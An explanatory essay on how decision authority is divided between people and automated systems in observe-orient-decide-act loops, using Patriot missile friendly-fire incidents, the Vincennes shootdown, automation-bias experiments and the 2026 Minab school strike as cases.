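# How decisions are divided between people and machines in shared observe-orient-decide-act loops

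## The loop and where authority can sit in it

A person and a machine that work on the same task usually share one control loop. One or both observe the situation, interpret it, choose an action and carry it out, and the result feeds into the next round. A radiologist and an image-reading program share such a loop when both examine the same scan, and so do a driver and a car that steers itself. One party holds decision authority, the recognised power to settle what happens and to overrule the other. The final decision-maker is the party that must choose the action for it to happen, or whose objection stops it. Designers and lawmakers very often make a person the final decision-maker, even where the machine has done nearly all the observing and interpreting.

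The usual vocabulary for such loops comes from John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who later worked on strategy. Boyd divided decision-making into observing, orienting, deciding and acting (OODA). Blaha (2018), in *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*, calls the loop a descriptive model and reports that critics find it too simple to capture how commanders think. This simplicity does little harm when dividing up authority, because four stages are enough to ask who does the work at each one and who can stop it.

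### Boyd's loop

Observation takes in what eyes and instruments pick up, what other people pass on, and the effects of one's own last action. Orientation turns that information into a picture of the situation. The diagram in Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* shows five elements in this stage: genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, new information, and "analyses/synthesis", which means taking an old picture apart and building a new one. Boyd labelled the decision stage "hypothesis" and the action stage "test". On this view, a decision is a guess about what will work, and acting on it tests that guess.

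Boyd thought orientation mattered most because it governs the other three stages. In *Organic Design for Command and Control*, a briefing whose last known printed version dates from 1987, he called it the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military word for the point of main effort. What people look for depends on what they already think is happening, and so do the options that occur to them. The other stages also influence orientation, since each pass through the loop adds experience that affects the next interpretation.

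After operations such as the evacuation of Saigon and the failed hostage rescue in Iran, the American military responded by buying more sensors, computers and display screens. Boyd thought this treated a human problem as a hardware problem. One of his examples, taken from the historian Martin van Creveld, is an Israeli general in the war of June 1967 who spent part of his time listening to the radio networks of the units below him. He once corrected an "entirely false" impression of the battle that was forming at a subordinate's headquarters. If he had waited to inspect that headquarters' decisions, he might have found the error too late.

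Popular versions of the loop show a circle of four steps. Boyd described it that way for years, and according to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* he was still describing a straight sequence in 1989. He drew the loop only once, in the 1990s, and the drawing is not a circle. Richards (2020), in *Boyd's OODA Loop*, explains the change with an objection from a British officer, Jim Storr. An army division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and about 24 to carry it out, so a division following the circle would need at least 36 hours to respond to anything. Divisions in the Gulf War reacted far faster. Storr argued that this was because they observed, interpreted and acted continuously and made decisions only occasionally.

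Storr concluded that there is no OODA loop. Richards, who worked with Boyd, thinks this objection rules out the simple circular version but not Boyd's own drawing. In that drawing, decisions and actions both send feedback to observation. Two arrows also lead from orientation, which Boyd labelled "implicit guidance and control". One goes back to observation, since orientation shapes what people attend to. The other goes directly to action and skips the decision stage, as when a trained pilot turns hard without choosing to. Richards thinks most actions in a conflict should happen this way.

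Because of those two arrows, a rule that gives a person authority over "the decision" covers less than it appears to once a machine takes over part of the loop. If the machine has done the orienting, its output has already shaped what the person looks at and which options are available, and some actions may follow without any separate decision for the person to make.

### Two models of a shared loop

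*Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions* (Preece, Armstrong and colleagues, 2018) adapts Boyd's loop to a public body that uses a trained model, a program that has derived its rules from past cases. Data from the outside world reach both the model and the human decision-maker, who may also be able to observe the world directly. Orientation consists of the model's output and the person's judgement, which both feed into a single decision. The division of authority ranges from the machine only advising to the machine deciding while the person holds a veto. The results of the action that follows become feedback data, which can be added to the training data if they show that the model needs retraining.

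For simplicity, Preece and colleagues leave out the arrows that show orientation directly guiding observation and action, so every action in their version follows a decision. This makes authority easy to locate, but it also hides the influence a model has before anyone decides.

Their most useful idea for present purposes is the "unknown known". Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made talk of knowns and unknowns famous in 2002, though he left this combination out. Preece and colleagues define it from the model's side: an unknown known is something the person knows and the model cannot, because it lies outside the data. A caseworker may know that a local factory paid three months of back wages in one sum in March. To a program that compares bank deposits with declared income, the same payment looks like concealed earnings. Here the person adds something that no improvement in the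 model's arithmetic would supply. (Against things that neither of them knows, a human check offers no such help.)

A person can add something to the machine's conclusion only if the loop lets them see more than that conclusion. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) point out in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* that many advisory systems do the observing and orienting, then bring the person in at the end as a safety checkpoint. That person has authority over the decision but very little information to base it on. In their simulated Mars landing experiment, participants followed wrong advice less often if they had first seen the surrounding conditions.

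Blaha's model has separate loops for the human and the machine. The machine loop has the same four stages, but its orientation depends on chip architecture instead of genetic heritage, an operating system instead of culture, and algorithms and stored data instead of experience. Blaha would add a model of the human operator so that the machine could predict what the operator is about to do or needs to be told.

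The two loops can connect loosely or tightly. In the loose version, which Blaha calls concurrent, each party runs its own loop and treats messages from the other as one input among many. For example, an unmanned aircraft out of radio contact and its operator on the ground both keep working, and a message may arrive too late to change anything. In the tight version, called integrated, each party's actions are what the other observes. A satellite controller works this way, since everything the controller knows about the satellite comes through the machine. If either party drops out, the joint activity stops, unless the designers have allowed the two loops to run separately as a fallback.

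Whether the person and the program make one decision together or two separately affects when disagreements arise. In the Preece model, they disagree before either acts, and a rule about whose view prevails can settle the disagreement. In Blaha's concurrent loops, each may have acted on its own understanding of the situation before the other finds out, so formal authority is only as effective as the communication link between them.

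### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers had been asking how much to hand over long before trained models were common. The best-known answer comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. Their scale has ten levels, which in the form later writers mostly use run as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
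2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

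A person who does nothing prevents the action at levels up to 5 but permits it from level 6 onwards.

A single ladder can't properly describe a machine that does a great deal at one stage and nothing at the next. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore give each of four stages its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. These match Boyd's four closely, though "analysing information" is narrower than orientation, which also includes the habits and history a person brings. Software that watches every camera in a building and picks out suspicious movement, but leaves a guard to choose what to do, scores high on the first two stages and low on the last two. The old ladder would place it somewhere in the middle, which describes it badly. Parasuraman and colleagues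 also warn that automation changes what people do and can create new work in coordinating with the machine. For example, a guard who used to watch screens now spends the shift judging alarms.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three coarser terms have become standard in law and military policy. With a human *in* the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it. With the human *out* of the loop, the machine acts and no one can step in during that cycle. Levels 1 to 5 of the ladder count as in the loop, level 6 as on the loop, and levels 7 to 10 as out of the loop.

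*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) ties the choice mainly to time and communication. Approval in advance suits separate actions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. Supervision suits cases where a person could not decide fast enough, or where nobody needs to approve every step. Leaving the person out may be appropriate where regular contact is impossible. This is sensible engineering advice, but it takes the speed of the task as given, and in many of the disputed cases somebody chose that speed.

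One system can use several of these arrangements at once. *Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs* (Saget, Legras and Coppin, 2008) sets authority separately for each task and for each OODA stage within it. For example, an unmanned aircraft's landing might have three modes at the action stage. In the first, the operator flies the aircraft down. In the second, it lands itself but the operator can disconnect the autopilot. In the third, it lands itself and nobody can intervene. Somebody must also choose the mode, which the paper treats as a second level of authority. Whoever can switch the aircraft into the third mode has more power than an operator who can only disconnect the autopilot in the second.

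The machine can overrule the person. Hobbs and Li describe Auto GCAS, a ground-collision system on F-16 fighters. The pilot flies while the system tracks the aircraft's position relative to the ground. When a crash is imminent, the system takes control for a few seconds, rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. By their account, it had saved 13 pilots since 2014. Its designers ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions", so it waits until after the point at which a human pilot would have pulled up. Pilots can still turn the system off, and one pilot in a study of trust in such systems thought a single mistake would probably lead them to do so.

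Researchers who study human error also use "out of the loop" for a person who has lost track of what the machine is doing. In this sense, a person can be out of the loop even when every action requires their approval. Blaha adds that a machine can be out of the loop too, if it misses a message from its human partner and acts on incomplete information.

Even an attentive person can show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. These two errors need different remedies. Asking a person to approve each recommendation gives them a chance to catch wrong advice, but it does not help with problems the machine failed to flag, because the person is never asked to review them.

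### A flagged benefits claim

In an imaginary benefits office, software compares claimants' bank records with their declared income and flags claims that look wrong, so it does most of the observing and a first round of orienting. A caseworker can open the file, telephone the claimant and reach a different view, which overrides the software's. The payment system then acts.

The office might adopt either of two rules. Under the approval rule, which puts the caseworker "in the loop", payment stops only if a caseworker approves the stop, with no time limit for deciding. Under the objection rule, which puts the caseworker "on the loop", payment stops unless a caseworker objects within a day.

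Suppose the software flags 100 claims in a day, 20 of them wrongly, and the caseworkers have time to review 40. Suppose too that those 40 are typical of the whole batch, and that the caseworkers judge every claim they review correctly. At the end of the day the results are these:

| | Approval rule | Objection rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that a caseworker reviews | 40 | 40 |
| Undue payments that stop | 32 | 80 |
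| Undue payments that continue | 48 | 0 |
| Rightful claimants who lose a payment | 0 | 12 |

The people, the software and the quality of the reviews are the same in both columns. The results differ only because of the 60 claims that nobody reviewed, where the default determines the outcome. Under the objection rule, the number of rightful claimants who lose money is the number of flags, times the share that are wrong, times the share that go unreviewed: 100 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 12. With enough staff to review every claim, the two rules would give identical results.

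Automation bias makes both columns worse. If the caseworkers accept half of the wrong flags they look at, the approval rule cuts off 4 rightful claimants and the objection rule 16. Which rule is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The office can try to recover an undue payment later, while a claimant who misses the rent may lose a home, which is a fair argument for the approval rule here. With a stolen bank card, the objection rule would probably be better.

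The example also shows the difference between authority, responsibility and accountability, which people often confuse. Authority is the power to make the final decision, which the caseworker has under both rules. Responsibility is the duty to do work properly, in this case to review the flags. Accountability is the obligation to explain an outcome and bear its legal, professional or moral consequences. Different parties can hold each of these. Preece and colleagues discuss public bodies that pay an outside company to build and manage the model but keep decision and action in-house. The company may then be responsible for the model's quality, while the agency is accountable to the claimant.

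Under the objection rule, the caseworkers had authority over all 60 unreviewed claims and a duty to review them, but no time to do so. If one of the 12 wrongly treated claimants asks who stopped the payment, the file will show that a caseworker could have objected and did not. It would be odd to call that a human decision, and harsh to hold the caseworker responsible for it. The records also show 92 stops without an objection, and a model retrained on these as confirmed cases would be learning mostly from claims that nobody had reviewed.

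### Why give a person the last word

People who want a human final decision-maker give four main reasons, and an arrangement that serves one of them may do nothing for another.

- The person may know something that bears on the case and lies outside the model's data, like the caseworker who has heard about the back wages.
- Someone has to answer for the outcome, and a court or a professional body can call a person to account in ways that have no equivalent for software.
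- The machine may have the wrong goal, such as fewer payments where the office wanted fewer mistaken ones, and a person who can overrule it limits the damage.
- Some hold that certain decisions about people belong to people, and would hold it even of a machine that never made a mistake.

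## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: a human veto with seconds to use it

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft on their own side, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard. Patriot is a ground-based system of radar, control station and launchers that defends an area against aircraft and missiles. Its crews had the authority to stop an engagement. The first reason for giving them that authority was that people may know something the machine does not. Others in the coalition knew that friendly aircraft were flying home, but the Patriot crews had little of that information and about a minute to use it.

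### How an engagement runs

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's cycle in Boyd's four stages.

| Stage | Machine | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Detects an object and classifies it | Adds outside information and context |
| Orient | Shows the track as a symbol for its class | Judges whether it is hostile and a valid target under the rules of engagement |
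| Decide, semi-automatic mode | Waits | Must authorise the shot |
| Decide, automatic mode | Fires unless someone halts it | May halt the shot |
| Act | Launches and guides the missile | May abort the missile in flight |

The crew is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. In both modes, the crew can overrule the computer if it acts in time.

Patriot's engineers took the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost nothing friendly flies there, and a mistaken shot would have been a minor concern in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where airliners and returning bombers fly. The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles flew too fast for crews to work through each engagement by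 hand, so crews switched to automatic. The Army was delighted with the result and, by Hawley's account, came to trust the mode far more than it should have. He also complains that the mode has few points at which an operator can influence an engagement short of stopping it.

### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent when a Patriot battery watching for ballistic missiles detected it, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

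Patriot's computer compares a track's flight profile with stored criteria. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions, were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world. A descending Tornado fitted them. The battery then sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, and got no reply. The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They had about one minute to decide, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

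The summary does not give the battery's mode. The board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But a crew that believes a missile is about to hit its radar has a strong reason not to wait.

Two failures led to the missing reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and certain power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send encrypted queries, known as Mode 4, but did not have the codes loaded for Mode 1, the unencrypted signal that every coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. It is uncertain how much they would have helped, because the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the flight.

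The battery also had little information from other units. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery, not the machine, was working alone. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

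### The F/A-18

Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 near Karbala as he was flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Investigators and Hawley give different accounts of the shootdown, and the difference bears on whether anybody decided to shoot.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's official account. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which entered it as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that it was the target. The reports seemed to confirm one another, and the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

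Hawley describes a different sequence. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so batteries kept their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April the system reported a false ballistic missile track, which engineers later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The battalion tactical director ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order caused a launch. The interceptor flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, switched on its seeker and found White's aircraft instead.

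Hawley led the Army's study of human performance in these incidents. His version explains how trained operators could confuse a jet with a much faster missile, which the official summary left unexplained. If he is right, the commanders improvised with the launcher switch to try to make the system fire only if a person approved, rather than unless a person objected, but the one person whose approval counted did not know he was giving it. On either account, the agreement between the batteries and the command centre was weaker evidence than it seemed, because their judgements were not independent.

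### What the investigators blamed

The British board listed eight contributory factors, and most originated far from the crew. It thought the classification criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It faulted rules of engagement that let a friendly aircraft be mistaken for a missile, and airspace procedures that took no account of where the Patriot batteries were. It found that crews were "trained to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms, so in training it was always right to follow the machine.

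The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, identified three shortfalls. The first was Mode 4 identification, which "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. The panel said it was puzzled that nobody had ever properly fixed it. The second was the weak connection between air-defence systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The third was Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suits a heavy missile attack. But over 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles.

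Those figures show how a system can be extremely accurate and still dangerous. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But US batteries engaged only 11 targets in the campaign, nine missiles and the two aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were against friendly aircraft. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a tiny rate of misidentification produces a large share of the alarms. An operator who hears that the system almost never mistakes an aircraft for a missile will easily make the error of concluding that it is almost never wrong when it identifies a target as a missile.

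Army officers had noticed part of the problem within months. According to a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills officers needed to track other aircraft "have atrophied" after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles.

In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley traces the causes further back, to "undisciplined automation" by the designers, who automated whatever they could and left people to monitor the rest, and "automation misuse" by the crews, who trusted the result too much. He puts little of the blame on the crews, who did what the Army had trained them to do. He had warned about this in a 1992 working paper that drew on existing research, later published in *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). The Army nevertheless reduced its crews'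 experience and shortened their training after the Gulf War. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever formal powers the crew has.

Nobody seems to have been punished. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found no negligence by the crew and that no one faced charges or discipline. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder, a much narrower explanation than the British one. In the F/A-18 case, according to Hawley, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation relied on hindsight, and a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that the case warranted no disciplinary action. White's father, a former combat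 pilot, did not want anyone disciplined either.

I find it hard to argue that a reprimand would have been fairer.

The tactical director could stop the missile, but the people who chose the classification criteria, shortened the training and left Mode 4 unrepaired had much more influence over what happened. No inquiry proposed reprimanding them.

### The Vincennes: a correct machine and a mistaken crew

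People also misidentify aircraft, so giving the Patriot crew more control would not have been enough to rule out a mistake in 2003. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and weapons control, had tracked the airliner correctly, but the ship's crew misidentified it and decided to fire.

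Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. An operator left his identification equipment pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds. It picked up a military signal, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and he assigned that signal to the airliner. The crew then took the airliner for an F-14 flying towards them. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that a sailor checked the published flight schedule but did not find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the schedule crossed a time zone and the flight was late.

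The most serious error concerned altitude. In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty established from the ship's data tapes that the airliner climbed continuously. In the last half-minute or so before the order to fire, a petty officer was reporting that it was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air defence had the same information on his console but passed on the report without looking. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. The large displays the captain was watching could not show altitude in real time.

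Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the petty officer became convinced an attack was under way and then unconsciously fitted the data to that belief. *The Vicennes incident* explores another explanation, that the computer-assigned track numbers of the airliner and a second aircraft were swapped. If so, somebody could have read out the second aircraft's altitude as the airliner's.

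Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the contact and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired had he relied only on the system's data. Among the reviewing officers, General George Crist thought the last false altitude report might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe doubted that it would have settled the question. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence officer, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn.

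The Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification from a machine in 2003. In 1988, the officers on Vincennes accepted a wrong report from a colleague even though the computer's information was correct. A rule of trusting the computer would have helped on Vincennes, but it did harm in the Patriot batteries. Both crews lacked the time, and perhaps the inclination, to check what they were told against a second source.

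### Experiments on automation bias

Accident investigations are a poor way to measure a bias toward trusting machines, because they leave out the occasions when that trust worked. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested for the bias with students on a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always correct, and some also had a highly but not perfectly reliable computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed more events than those without it (errors of omission). When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students also followed it against both their training and the gauges (errors of commission). The error of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado resembles an error of commission, except that the crew had no gauge that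 was always correct.

The same researchers tested accountability in a follow-up experiment published in 2000. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for something else, such as speed, did not have that benefit. The finding may not carry over to Patriot crews, who had to answer for speed as well as accuracy and whose doctrine told them to engage early. In 1998, Mosier and colleagues found that professional pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

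Training had a more limited effect. In another experiment by Skitka's group, teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone, so a second operator may not be an effective safeguard. In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. They attributed it largely to attention, because people with several tasks look less often at the one a machine seems to be handling.

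Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked how familiarity with AI changes reliance on it. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course might therefore make operators worse before it makes them better. The study compared different people at one time, though, and most of them were civilians with nothing at stake, so it cannot show what training would do to a missile crew. (Automation bias among doctors comes up with breast cancer screening.)

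In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) cite research in which people accepted 60 to 80 per cent of automated recommendations even when these were wrong. That range must depend heavily on the task and on how easily people can check the answer. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose that military academies make officers practise challenging a system's advice and keep records of their reasoning. Both ideas fit the accountability experiments, but they are untested.

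### Why a rare veto is hard to use

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence branch, described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In 2003, the United States deployed up to 40 Patriot fire units for about 30 days, or roughly 1,200 unit-days, and two engagements needed a veto. At that rate of one per 600 unit-days, most crews would have gone through the entire war, and several more like it, without seeing an engagement they should have vetoed.

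People are bad at staying alert for something so rare, and they get no practice at it. An operator learns what normal tracks look like by controlling each engagement by hand. Operators who watch a computer do it gradually lose that sense, and then have to recover it within the minute available. Hawley thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

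The stakes also favor allowing the shot. A crew that wrongly vetoes a shot at a real anti-radiation missile may die within the minute, whereas if it wrongly allows a shot, someone else dies and the crew learns of it afterwards. To hold fire, the operators need a definite reason to think the machine is mistaken, and the battery that shot down the Tornado had no link that could readily have given them one.

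Simulators could provide the missing practice by presenting false alarms far more often than war does. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and began teaching crews how to query a classification, but progress was slow. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that in 2005 and 2006, a unit preparing for a test of new Patriot software completed its training events without meeting its performance objectives. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. He also blamed the personnel system, which moves soldiers to other jobs before they become proficient.

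### When there is no time to ask

Defenders of automatic fire have a strong case. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reports that Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, and credits it with saving many lives. The Defense Science Board, despite its criticisms, called the missile defence a substantial success and rated eight of the nine interceptions as certain and the ninth as probable. Hawley himself accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot.

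The Air Force's response to the F/A-18 shootdown also supports them. It withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get approval, so the rule "took Patriot out of the fight", in Hawley's words. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles at the areas Patriot defended, so the delay harmed no one.

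One compromise is to let the machine fire at ballistic missiles on its own and require human approval for anything slower. This helps, but it gives the crew no protection when the machine misclassifies a target. On Hawley's account, the batteries that killed White were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles only, and the system had classified a false track as a ballistic missile.

The Army later replaced the improvised standby arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe. While it is on, the launchers can stay ready, but operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. This at least makes the approval rule visible to the operators applying it. In 2017 the Air Force still held engagement authority over Patriot shots.

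Patriot can still fire automatically in 2026. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group ARI, lists it with Aegis and the Phalanx ship-defence gun among the American systems that can select and engage targets themselves under defined conditions. ARI wants certification before the government awards a contract. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service, and the Patriot record supports this.

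Attacks that mix drones with cruise missiles now create the same difficulty at sea. On 22 December 2024, after such an attack by Yemen's Houthi forces, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two returning Navy F/A-18s for anti-ship missiles. It shot down one, whose crew ejected safely, and narrowly missed the other. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation, which found many problems similar to those of 2003: the identification system kept failing, the data link dropped out, and the sailors on watch did not know that identification was down. Some calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored.

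This time the investigators held a person responsible. They acknowledged the faulty equipment but judged the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", because he could have understood and reduced the problems. The Navy replaced him about a month later. It has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. Losses to friendly fire, which the Pentagon now calls "incorrect targeting", have continued in the war with Iran. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three F-15E fighters in March 2026, and that another American aircraft brought down an F-16 in December.

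## The Maven targeting system and the Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. It killed around 150 people or more, most of them children. The US military's target database still listed the site as part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. The people who reviewed the site had years before the war and days before the strike to find the error, while a Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute to question what its computer showed, but the error at Minab went uncorrected.

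### What Maven does and where people approve

American staff plan strikes like this one in the Maven Smart System, a program from the software company Palantir. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that they click, drag and drop on a single screen to do work that used to take hours or days.

Maven observes by taking in satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other feeds. For a fixed site, though, much depends on a record that somebody wrote years earlier. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of potential targets, and Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* notes that each target has a "basic encyclopedia" reference. The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which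 summarises Los Angeles Times reporting.

During orientation, Maven combines all this into one picture. Claude, a large language model from Anthropic, scans and summarises the relevant documents. At the decision stage, Maven can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and work out the fuel and munitions for each. A commander then decides whether to strike, and ships or aircraft carry out the strike. This is a human-in-the-loop arrangement. The decision itself is at about level 4 of Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, and most of the automation comes before it.

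Several people can stop a strike on a fixed target before it happens. The site must first be on a target list that US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, has built up over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. An optional step called target vetting checks the intelligence behind an entry. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. Finally, the commander must approve the strike. If a person and the system disagree at any of these points, the person's judgement should prevail. Military experts told Albergotti that the Minab site would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school.

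### How the school stayed on the list

The school stands on land that used to belong to the base. Satellite images from 2013 show the two in one compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which draws on CNN's reporting. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings.

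At least one American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. That tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who develop targets. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in MIDB, whose replacement is years behind schedule.

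The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, after the fence, the entrance and the play area had all appeared. If so, newer pictures were not the main thing missing. Reviewers had images of a separate walled site with a playground and apparently took it for part of a naval base, because that is what the entry told them to expect. Boyd would have recognised this as orientation governing observation. (It is also possible that nobody looked at the images for more than a moment.)

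Three sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets carried alerts warning that intelligence on sites in Iran was years out of date and needed rechecking. Two of them said senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

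### The strike and the number of dead

The first reports of strikes in the area came at about 10:45 on a Saturday morning, the start of the Iranian working week. Satellite images show at least six precise hits inside the naval compound and another on the school, which adjoins the compound's north-west corner. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles struck the school. Iranian state television published photographs of fragments that experts consider consistent with an American Tomahawk, but KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cautions that they could have come from a strike on the base next door.

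Counts of the dead vary with who is counting:

- The UN mission reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
- Iranian state media gave 168 children and 14 adults, in Cohen's report.
- Iranian authorities gave a total of at least 175, the figure in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).
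- Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died, as Reuters (2026) reported in March.
- Michigan Public (2026) put the toll at no fewer than 165 civilians, also in March.

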